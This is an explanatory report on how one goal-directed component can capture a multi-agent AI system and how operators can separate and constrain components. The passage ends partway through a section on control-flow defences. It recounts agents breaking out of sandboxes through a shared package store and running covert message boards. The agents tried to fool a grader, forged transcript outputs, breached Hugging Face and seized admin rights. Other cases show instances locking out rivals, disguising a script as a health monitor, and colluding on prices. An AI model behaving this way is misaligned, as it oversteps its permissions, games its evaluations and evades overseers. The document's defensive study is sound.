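# Detecting and Containing a Goal-Directed Component in a Composite AI System

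## What a composite AI system is and how one component can capture it

A composite AI system consists of several components that an operator can address separately and whose outputs affect one another. A component is one running instance of a model together with its role, instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Companies use such systems to write software and search it for security flaws, because several instances can work side by side and each needs only the information for its own part. Dividing the work also creates the risk that one component will pursue a goal its operators never gave it and, because the others depend on its output, draw them into serving that goal.

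*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of composite AI systems, defines these systems by interaction: at least two participants must be able to affect each other through messages, shared state (anything several components can read or write, such as files, memory stores and logs), group decisions or delegated actions. The number of models does not matter, so seven instances of one model can form a composite system, but a single agent that plans, criticises and verifies its own work is not one.

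### From AI services to teams of agents

The idea predates present systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not be a single all-purpose mind. He described a growing stock of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translation or route planning, and noted that narrow services can be combined into complex ones, with some coordinating the rest. He also objected to treating such a collection as a single agent, because clients can switch between competing agents and there is no standard way to combine the agents' separate goals into one goal for the whole. He did warn that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he left the conditions for avoiding it to further study.

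Recent teams of agents broadly resemble this picture. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin described how the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project, producing over a million lines of code. Willison (2026) summarised the design in a note under the same title. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

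Components today are often copies of one general model, so such teams can depart from Drexler's expectation that narrow services would lack abilities outside their task. He thought cost-conscious developers would not pay for the extra abilities, so an efficient translation system, for example, would never plan a vehicle's path. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. A coder in such a team has the same underlying abilities as the manager, and only its instructions, tools and permissions keep it to its role.

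Consider a smaller system of this kind, which maintains a company's software.

| Component | Job | What the others get from it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits bug reports and requests into tasks | Task descriptions | Writes to the task board |
| Three coders | Change the code | Proposed changes | Write to working copies of the code |
| Reviewer | Approves or rejects each change | Verdicts and comments | Merges approved changes |
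| Tester | Runs the merged code against the tests | Test reports | Runs code in a test environment |
| Deployer | Releases the tested version to customers | Release log | Holds the keys to the live servers |

All seven components run on the same model and can read and write a notes file that carries lessons from one task to the next.

Suppose one coder works to keep a particular outside code library in the product, although nobody asked for it. If the coder slips the library into one change, the result is one bad change. But if the planner then creates tasks that need the library, the other coders build on it, the reviewer lets it through and the deployer ships it, the coder has captured the composite. A composite is captured when one component's goal, rather than the assigned task, determines what much of the composite does.

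### Faults and ends

A component can do a lot of damage without having a goal of its own. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's error spreads through the network and the other agents reinforce it. Agents doing ordinary work can also cause a breakdown together. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without any agent steering the others, they flooded the system with automated requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

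A goal-directed component differs from one that is making a mistake in how it responds when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The company could test for this by blocking the unwanted library from its package registry. A coder that had been adding the library by mistake would keep writing the same line, which would now fail, while a coder that has the goal of including the library would look for another way to do it, perhaps by copying the source code across by hand or by writing in the notes file that older products depend on it.

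By this definition, a coder that works as intended is also an agent, since it tries a second fix when the first one fails. A component is goal-directed, in the sense that matters for capture, when its adjustments keep bringing about an end its operators did not give it. An ordinary fault does not depend on whether the system is being tested, so its rate in testing is a fair guide to its rate in use, as long as the inputs are similar. A component that adjusts to its surroundings may also adjust to the test, so its behavior in testing may be a less reliable guide.

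### Four routes to influence

The planner has the most obvious route to capturing the system, because it assigns the work. In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 84 user tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work for a system with a planner and an executor, and inserted malicious instructions at different points. The instructions succeeded more often when they entered at the planner's stage than at the executor's. Using a weak model as the planner also reduced the system's performance more than using one as the executor.

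Part of the planner's power is that the components below it receive only fragments of the task. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts how a hacking group had Anthropic's model Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then had other Claude agents carry them out. In the experiments of *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025), orchestrators (the components that direct the others) in rare cases continued a task even after a coding agent had clearly refused it. In a significant share of the successful attacks, no agent recognised or refused the request, which the researchers attribute partly to the limited context that sub-agents receive.

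A component with no authority over the others can still influence them, including the planner, by writing text that they read. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) shows that altering the descriptions worker agents give of themselves can lead a planner to leave particular workers out of the plan. This happened with all six planner models tested.

False reports work in a similar way. Anthropic gave an agent four sources, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate, and never told the agent that a source might be unreliable. The honest reports overlapped with the false ones, so the agent could in principle have identified the unreliable source. At higher rates of false reports, the accuracy of routing decisions fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. In the software system, any component can write false reports in the notes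 file, and a false note keeps misleading other components after the one that wrote it is gone.

A third route to capture is through permissions. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language, and let them discover one another. In many runs, one instance ended the conflict by locking the others' accounts or revoking their administrator rights. The deployer in the software system could do something similar because only it can change what customers receive. A component can also exploit permissions that another component holds. Yang and colleagues trace an attack in which outside text enters a system, trusted participants pass it along, and it causes a component with privileged tools to act. Each handover can look valid to the component that receives it.

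The last route is through the component that checks the work. A reviewer with its own goal can approve changes it should stop. It can also reject every change that lacks the library until the coders, whose only goal is to close their tasks, add it. There is less direct evidence on captured checkers than on captured planners, but Yang and colleagues point out that centralised control may let an operator see more while making a failure of the control layer more harmful.

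### Where an unwanted end comes from

The first possible source is training, during which a model may learn a goal that it pursues, perhaps covertly, across many contexts. Every copy of the model starts with that goal because the copies share its learned parameters. If all seven components of the software system run on such a model, replacing the planner with a fresh copy does not remove the goal, and a second copy that checks the first has it too.

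A goal can also arise in context, during a hard task. A coder that cannot fix a failing test may try to make the test report a pass by any means available. In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A fresh copy of the component does not start with such a goal, but it may well acquire it in the same situation.

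Copies of the same model can behave alike even in small things. When Anthropic started a group of agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 out of 30 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Anderson argues that when one instance goes wrong in context, others are likely to follow, either because the idea spreads from agent to agent or because they all meet the same feature in a shared environment. Evidence that a model has no stable goal across contexts would therefore not rule out a sudden turn by many copies at once. Agents in real use will have more varied contexts than Anthropic's did, which should weaken the effect.

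Someone outside the system may also plant the goal. For example, a bug report might contain a sentence that instructs any AI reading it to add the library, and a component that follows the instruction is a hijacked component. The text doesn't affect copies that never read it, but those that do are likely to be hijacked together, because agents on similar models tend to share weaknesses to the same inputs. Reid and colleagues call this problem monoculture collapse. The text reaches one component if it is in a bug report that only the planner opens, but it can reach all seven once the planner copies it into the notes file.

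### How strong the adversary is

Components whose goals have the same source can differ in how hard they are to stop. Three properties affect this difficulty, and a component can have any of them without the others.

A persistent component can carry its goal across tasks, sessions or resets. The coder that wants to keep the library might write in the notes file that removing it breaks the build, so that tomorrow's coder, which starts with no memory, adopts the same goal. A goal can also persist without any planning. A planted sentence can persist if it includes an instruction to copy it into the notes, and a goal from training persists because it is part of the model itself. Anderson adds that any process that removes rogue groups of agents will tend to leave the ones with the most persistent goals.

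A strategic component chooses its behaviour based on the defences it expects. In the software system, a strategic coder would keep its changes clean while the reviewer reads every line, and would add the library in a large, dull update that the reviewer only skims. A small-scale real case occurred in Anthropic's three-way conflict, where one instance of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that kept killing its rivals' processes. It reasoned that the rivals might search for the script by name, so it gave the script a random name and disguised it as a system health monitor.

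Collusion is coordination between components that their operators did not authorise and that serves a purpose other than the task. For example, a coder might put an agreed phrase in the description of a change, and the reviewer might approve any change that contains it. Anthropic observed collusion in a pricing game among three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without any direct channel still matched prices to the penny using a public listings board. Components can collude without being strategic towards the operator. For example, two that have read the same planted text can work together without considering the defences.

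### Why the rest of the system may not resist

Drexler saw the components' lack of a common goal as an advantage. Agents can compete for a task or criticise one another's proposals, and he thought operators could readily avoid collusion among them. But without a common goal, a coding component assigned to close a ticket has no particular reason to check where the product as a whole is heading, so a component with a goal for the whole product may meet little opposition.

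Experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues give this worry some support. They asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. Together these behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the same behaviours explained them less well.

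None of these agents was an adversary, and all of them knew both goals, so extending this result to capture is an inference. It is plausible because a team that overlooks a danger nobody is hiding is unlikely to do better against a component that hides one. Training may add to the problem. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training its models to work under an orchestrator played an important part in making agents defer to other agents.

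The most reliable remedy in the sepsis experiment was a written safety specification combined with one coder who was responsible for the whole system and could edit any file. This fills the gap if the team is honest, but it also gives one component two of the routes to influence, checking and broad permissions. If the coder in that safety lead role had its own goal, it would be very well placed to capture the rest of the system.

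An operator who cannot be sure of any single component has five main defences. Separation gives each component its own environment and only the permissions its job requires. Restricted communication limits the content and form of messages between components. Duplication gives the same job to components that run on different models and compares the results. Mutual checking has components inspect one another's work, even though the operator fully trusts none of them. A state reset returns a component, or the whole composite, to an earlier known state. To use these defences well, the operator also needs to measure when one component is steering the rest and test whether the defences still work in combination.

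## The 2026 OpenAI incident as a test of isolation, resets and logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a place where they could leave one another messages, and so became a composite system. The incident was an unplanned test of isolation, resets and logs against hundreds of cooperating agents.

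The fullest account comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on August 26. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day, with more detail on the months before the attack and the days after.

### From a note to an attack

Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed virtual computer with no direct internet access. To install software, it had to go through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally and that could reach the internet. Many sandboxes shared the same store.

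On May 12, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A security alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

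Heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and on July 6 replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), clearing the board was a side effect of the repair, and the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant.

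OpenAI allowed its cyber evaluations to restart on July 7. The evaluation behind the incident, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. By the afternoon of July 8, some of them had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. Late that evening, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas.

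Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had sent over 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent the following days trying to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it.

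On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 agents began extracting private data from Hugging Face's servers, and by about 16:00 UTC they could run their own commands there. By the next morning they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

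OpenAI's defences played no known part in ending the attack. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, which METR attributes to an outside process it has not identified. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the intrusion until July 20.

Meanwhile the agents had returned to OpenAI's systems. On July 13 they took administrator control of the rebuilt store. On July 19 agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to regain that control. That day agents also became administrators of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. Between the first alert at 12:03 UTC and 17:37, when responders began stopping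 the evaluation, the agents reached the secrets and took over the machine hosting the store.

OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May, so the behaviour was not limited to one test. METR adds that other companies' agents have done the same, and cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

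### The coordinator

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The successor reasoned that too many agents were duplicating effort and that it should delegate the work instead of owning all of it. The successor became one of the board's main organisers.

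METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, as it slowed down and others took over. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to almost a half. Agents also do not necessarily carry out the assignments they receive.

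The coordinator had already seen its flag by the forbidden route. The agents called this being "poisoned", because they expected the grader to find the flag in their transcripts and disqualify them. The coordinator therefore tried to find a general way to make a cheat look legitimate and a way to erase the evidence of an earlier one. More than 15% of its assignments concerned manipulating transcripts.

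It also found agents to take risks for the others. It often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One recruiter told its target that it was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result could "save hundreds".

The coordinator's influence shows fairly clearly in one line of work. On July 9 some agents left behind small programs to report on the grader after the agents themselves had shut down. These attempts had largely stopped when the coordinator made them a priority and named new agents to lead them. Early on July 11 a recruited agent, with help from about a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader.

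### Capture or a shared motive

The coordinator directed a lot of work, but it had not necessarily captured the other agents. Many were already pursuing the same projects when it arrived, and most had similar reasons for doing so. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. They were also stuck on the same kind of task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

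METR took 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents did so, and had an AI classifier read their transcripts. The classifier listed each agent's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
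| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter appeared to join because another agent had assigned them the work. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the gap between the first row and the fifth is large enough that it would remain even if many of them were wrong. The table also shows that most of the models were trying to find out how the test would be graded, which corrects OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, that they were narrowly focused on finding a solution to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

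The attack did not depend on this coordinator either. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun with PHASEONE10841, and other agents organised the intrusion. The coordinator joined on the chance that Hugging Face hosted the programs it had to break into, and it lost interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection. Its share of assignments was falling while the attack grew.

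A better test would have been to remove the coordinators and leave the other agents running. The mass stop on July 12 ended the runs of all eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, but it also stopped many of the other agents, so the later drop in activity does not measure how much the coordinators mattered. On July 13 a different agent was coordinating the work against OpenAI's package store, which suggests that others could fill the role.

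The coordinator therefore looks more like an organiser of a goal that many agents already had than a component that imposed its own. The group's influence on individual agents is stronger evidence of capture. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, because it would lose its own chance of passing. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed. OpenAI describes another case, in which an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. The assigned task no longer guided these agents, and the agent that gave up its run was no longer guided by its interest in a good score either.

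Few agents objected. Some read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised machine, and the agent that had proposed it complied. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting was not their task, others saw no way to do it, and some reported problems on the board instead. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through a tool it provided, and it believes this habit carried over to channels it had never approved.

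### What isolation did

The sandboxes failed to isolate the agents because they shared a package store that was not designed to keep its users apart. Permission to install packages was enough to post a message. After the outage in July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the known route to administrator rights, but the agents' next method of posting needed no credentials.

The agents also used more than one channel. The first board after the rebuild used a different part of the store from the main board, and METR found agents passing files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. On July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI later removed the store from that research environment.

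Each repair closed one route, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. They had tasks they could not solve and, as OpenAI acknowledges, they rarely gave up. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. That might reduce attempts to get around the sandbox, though it would do little against a component whose goal does not come from its task.

### What resets did

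The agents' sandboxes went through several waves of resets between July 9 and July 12. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it could not remember sending. Others began saving their notes on the board so they could recover them, and one built a system that automatically recorded when resets happened.

Some poisoned agents looked for ways to trigger a reset, because a reset also deleted the latest part of an agent's transcript and could have removed the evidence of cheating. METR saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13. The resets that did happen deleted the records of an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. OpenAI does not appear to have aimed these resets at the agents, so they are only a rough guide to how resets would work as a planned defence.

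The rebuild of the store on July 6 was a more thorough reset because it also cleared the shared state, and it held for about two and a half days. PHASEONE10841 did not know about the other board active that day and worked out for itself that it could leave messages. Training may have prepared its model to do this, and erasing the messages did not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board had trained while the first one was in use. In a training run that contributed to their model, the rate of more serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

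The reverse happened on July 19. The model had different final training, but the material left in the store was enough for its agents to gain administrator rights. Containment can therefore also fail when an operator replaces the model but keeps the shared state. OpenAI eventually rebuilt the compromised cluster and its storage, and by July 23 it had reported the whole family of research models shut down. On July 29 it found and stopped one more saved version that was still running.

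### What the logs were worth

At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They shared tools that made a transcript show a different command or output from the real one. METR found successful forgeries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All of these forgeries were small, obvious tests. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed several known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841.

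OpenAI, by contrast, states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may describe different things. As far as METR could tell, agents did not edit the stored transcripts afterwards. They interfered with the sandbox, which then returned a false result, and the log recorded that result accurately. This misleads anyone who relies on the log much as an edited transcript would, so an operator should give more weight to METR's finding. The forgeries could still be noticed, however, because the steps needed to set them up appeared in the transcript.

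The agents left their written reasoning alone. METR looked for cases where they had manipulated it to fool the grader and found none, although a grader with the full transcript could have read it. This helped the investigators a great deal, but other systems may behave differently. These agents were trying to deceive an automated grader and very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. A component that expected humans to read its reasoning would have more incentive to disguise it.

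The messages were fairly reliable evidence. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. It saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. It cannot rule out that messages were altered before OpenAI copied the board on July 20, because agents had already gained administrator control of the store.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI asked METR to cover June 26 to July 13, but almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Their assignment did not include the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the boards used during training. They could not query the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that it marked any important redaction. The investigators were not paid, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage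 companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting decisions.

They first worked with roughly 285 transcripts, which held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI gave them a much fuller set in mid-August, and only then did they learn that agents had successfully forged parts of their transcripts. The final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, so the analysts were untrusted monitors, meaning AI components that check others but might have unwanted goals of their own. METR caught no deliberate deception by the analysts but is not confident that it would have. It did find that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review. One analyst failed to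 make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change under an innocent description. A second analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved it. METR also warns that its analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which is another reason to be cautious about the coordinator's importance.

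OpenAI's usual safeguards were largely absent, so the incident tested isolation, resets and logs with little live monitoring behind them. OpenAI had left off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Its monitors for the models' written reasoning, which already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it reached that conclusion after studying the incident and improving the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse against unfamiliar behaviour. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and on June 27 the responders traced an alert to the message board but let the evaluation continue.

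## Separating components and limiting what each can do

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, but they shared a package store and used it to exchange messages. An operator who wants to separate components therefore has to find everything they share. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every component's permissions, memory and shared services.
2. Draw which component can affect which.
3. Remove each link that the task does not need.
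4. Put credentials, logs and the power to start new components where no component can reach them.

### Counting the links in the software system

In the software company's system, the shared notes file removes much of the separation between components, even though each component's own permissions look modest. Suppose the operator counts a link from one component to another whenever the first can change something that the second reads or runs. All seven components can read and write the notes file, so each has a link to the other six, for a total of 42 links.

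The task needs far fewer.

| Link | What it carries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to each coder | Task descriptions | 3 |
| Each coder to the reviewer | Proposed changes | 3 |
| Reviewer to each coder | Verdicts and comments | 3 |
| Reviewer to the tester | Merged code | 1 |
| Tester to the planner | Reports of failed tests | 1 |
| Tester to the deployer | The tested version | 1 |
| **Total** | | **12** |

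The operator cuts the links from 42 to 12 by replacing the notes file with a private file for each component, giving each coder a working copy that the others cannot open, and sending the release log to a person. The drawback is that a coder no longer learns from another coder's mistakes unless the reviewer passes the lesson on.

The drop from 42 to 12 also overstates the gain, because influence can travel through several components. A coder can still affect the planner by writing code that passes review and then fails a test. If indirect routes count, one component can still affect another in 36 of the 42 possible pairs, and only the deployer can't affect any other component. The main gain is that a coder can now affect the rest of the system only through the reviewer.

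Some links matter much more than others. If failed tests go to the person who files the bug reports instead of straight to the planner, the system loses only one more link, but the number of connected pairs falls from 36 to 27. That reduction may well be worth the person's time.

Cutting links that the task needs lowers performance. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares defences for teams of agents under attack, including two that isolate suspect agents during a run. On a set of common-sense questions, the teams scored 98.9% without an attack and 16.1% under attack with no defence. The two isolation methods raised the score to only 78.9% and 73.5%, because they also interrupted reasoning that depended on several agents.

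### Least privilege

The third and fourth steps apply the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. Computer scientists had formalised the principle by 1975, but few organisations achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed.

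For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. A coding agent would then have access to the files for one bug, and would lose that access when the task closed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the operator has to restrict each tool to the steps that need it, and to limit which tools a component can see, what it can pass to them, how much data they return, and how much authority it can hand to another component.

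Older systems often trusted a program to hold its own credentials and pass narrower ones to its helpers. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an operator cannot trust a language-model agent to do this, so something outside the agent has to decide its permissions.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, describe a system with this structure. Components can reach tools and models only through a gateway, a trusted program that checks each request. Every subtask comes with a set of capabilities, and the system accepts a plan only if that set lies within both what the component offers and what the user has allowed for the task:

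C(subtask) ⊆ C(component) ∩ C(task)

The gateway forwards a request only if it comes from the component currently at work and is either in the permitted set or authorised by the user as an exception. Once the subtask ends, the gateway refuses all requests from that component. Components cannot start other components or see the whole plan.

In the software system, such a gateway would hold the keys to the live servers instead of the deployer. The deployer could request a release, but the gateway would release only a version that the reviewer had merged and the tester had passed. The gateway would also write the log of requests, so that no component could edit it. The power to start components should also be kept outside the components, because a coder that could start a second reviewer might get its own changes approved.

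Permissions also tend to spread when one component hands work to another. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use access tokens that a component can narrow but never widen. Each token carries a list of restrictions and a signature, which a keyed hash function, HMAC, builds up one restriction at a time:

- s₀ = HMAC(secret, request number)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "projects only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

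A component that receives s₂ can add a further restriction by hashing again. It cannot remove the "read only" restriction, because that would require s₁, which cannot be computed from s₂. Only the issuer knows the secret, and it checks the token by recomputing the chain. CAPMAS also picks the initial permissions by matching the user's request against a list of what the system can do. This removed 99.5% of the unnecessary privileges that agents would have had by inheriting all the user's rights. However, the design assumes that the agents' code is not malicious, so it does not cover a component that gives its broader token to a partner.

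### Execution, memory, permissions and identity

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences by where separation first breaks down. It distinguishes five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and execution, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. Each interface between components has a contract that sets the trust, authority, capability and state that may cross it. A message that crosses an interface is a violation only when it has more effect than the contract allows, for example when a coder's comment works as an order to the planner.

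This makes it possible to locate the first failure in a chain. Suppose a planted sentence in a bug report leads the planner to create a task, a coder to add a library and the deployer to ship it. The first failure is the planner treating outside text as an instruction. Stricter control of the deployer might limit the damage, but similar text could still mislead the planner.

An operator can enforce these contracts with four kinds of isolation, including execution isolation and permission isolation. Execution isolation gives each component its own environment, so that code it runs cannot access another component's files or processes. With permission isolation, the gateway enforces least privilege by allowing each component only the permissions it needs.

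Memory isolation controls what components can store and who can read it later. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) recommends treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with access controls and checks on whatever a component retrieves. Long-term memory needs particular care because a corrupted entry can affect later sessions. Jing and colleagues add that undoing an attack is much harder when agents share memory.

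Identity isolation stops a component from gaining authority by presenting itself as something else. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems in which an orchestrator could consult four helpers, one of which had a risky goal. When another helper's evidence contradicted the risky helper, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72% of cases on average. Swapping the labels that showed which helpers belonged to the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often it obtained the risky response. Hiding these labels was the most consistent of the three defences tested. An operator should therefore tie permissions to an identity that the gateway assigns, and show the orchestrator only the labels it needs.

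Jing and colleagues found that researchers have studied isolation between agents less systematically than attacks through user input or outside content, so there is less evidence for this part of the defence.

### What shared administrative rights allow

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with three instances rewriting one program in different languages, each instance had its own virtual machine. But the program ran on a fourth machine that they shared, where they had enough administrative power to disable one another's accounts.

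Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, over four hours. Some ended when one instance locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these one instance had first locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

One instance of Mythos Preview noted that it had full control of the machine and could revoke the others' rights. It called this "very aggressive" but weighed it against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances peacefully agreed to let a performance contest decide the language, but in one of those runs the instance working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral and would probably favour Rust.

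The high truce rate is an encouraging sign about Mythos 5, but it is not evidence that the setup was safe. All the models worked under the same arrangement, so the difference in outcomes came from how they used their administrative rights. A component with a hidden goal could use the same commands. The operator could have prevented the lockouts by giving each instance its own folder and no administrative rights, with a separate program controlling which version went live. The three tasks would still have conflicted, and a person would have had to choose between them.

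### Holding a run to a written plan

Permissions limit what each component can do, but permitted actions can still cause harm if they happen in the wrong order. For example, the deployer may release software, but only after the tester has run it. Control-flow enforcement fixes the order in advance and blocks departures from it.

ControlValve is a defence of this kind. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed it after showing that attackers could redirect a system's orchestration towards unsafe actions even when advanced models checked each call against the original objective. It works as follows:

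1. Before the run, a language model uses trusted information to write a graph of permitted calls, which sets out which component may follow which.
2. The model also writes a rule in ordinary language for each link, such as "call the deployer only with a version that has passed its tests".
3. During the run, a fixed check blocks any call that is not on the graph.
4. If the call is on the graph, a language model judges whether its content and context obey the rule for that link.
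5. If a call fails a check, the system looks for another component that the graph permits.

For the software system, the graph might run from the planner to a coder to the reviewer, then either back to the coder or on to the tester, and from the tester to the deployer. The fixed check rejects any other route, whatever a component says. The rules are weaker because a model writes them and a model applies them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that if the rules are too loose at the start, the gap remains for the whole task.

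Mallick and colleagues tested ControlValve by giving a team of six roles 14 tasks and making the component that reads files malicious. The component's 14 possible objectives included running a planted script and ending the task early. For each combination of model and defence, they ran 820 trials with an attack and 70 without one. The undefended system was Magentic-One, whose orchestrator revises its plan freely.

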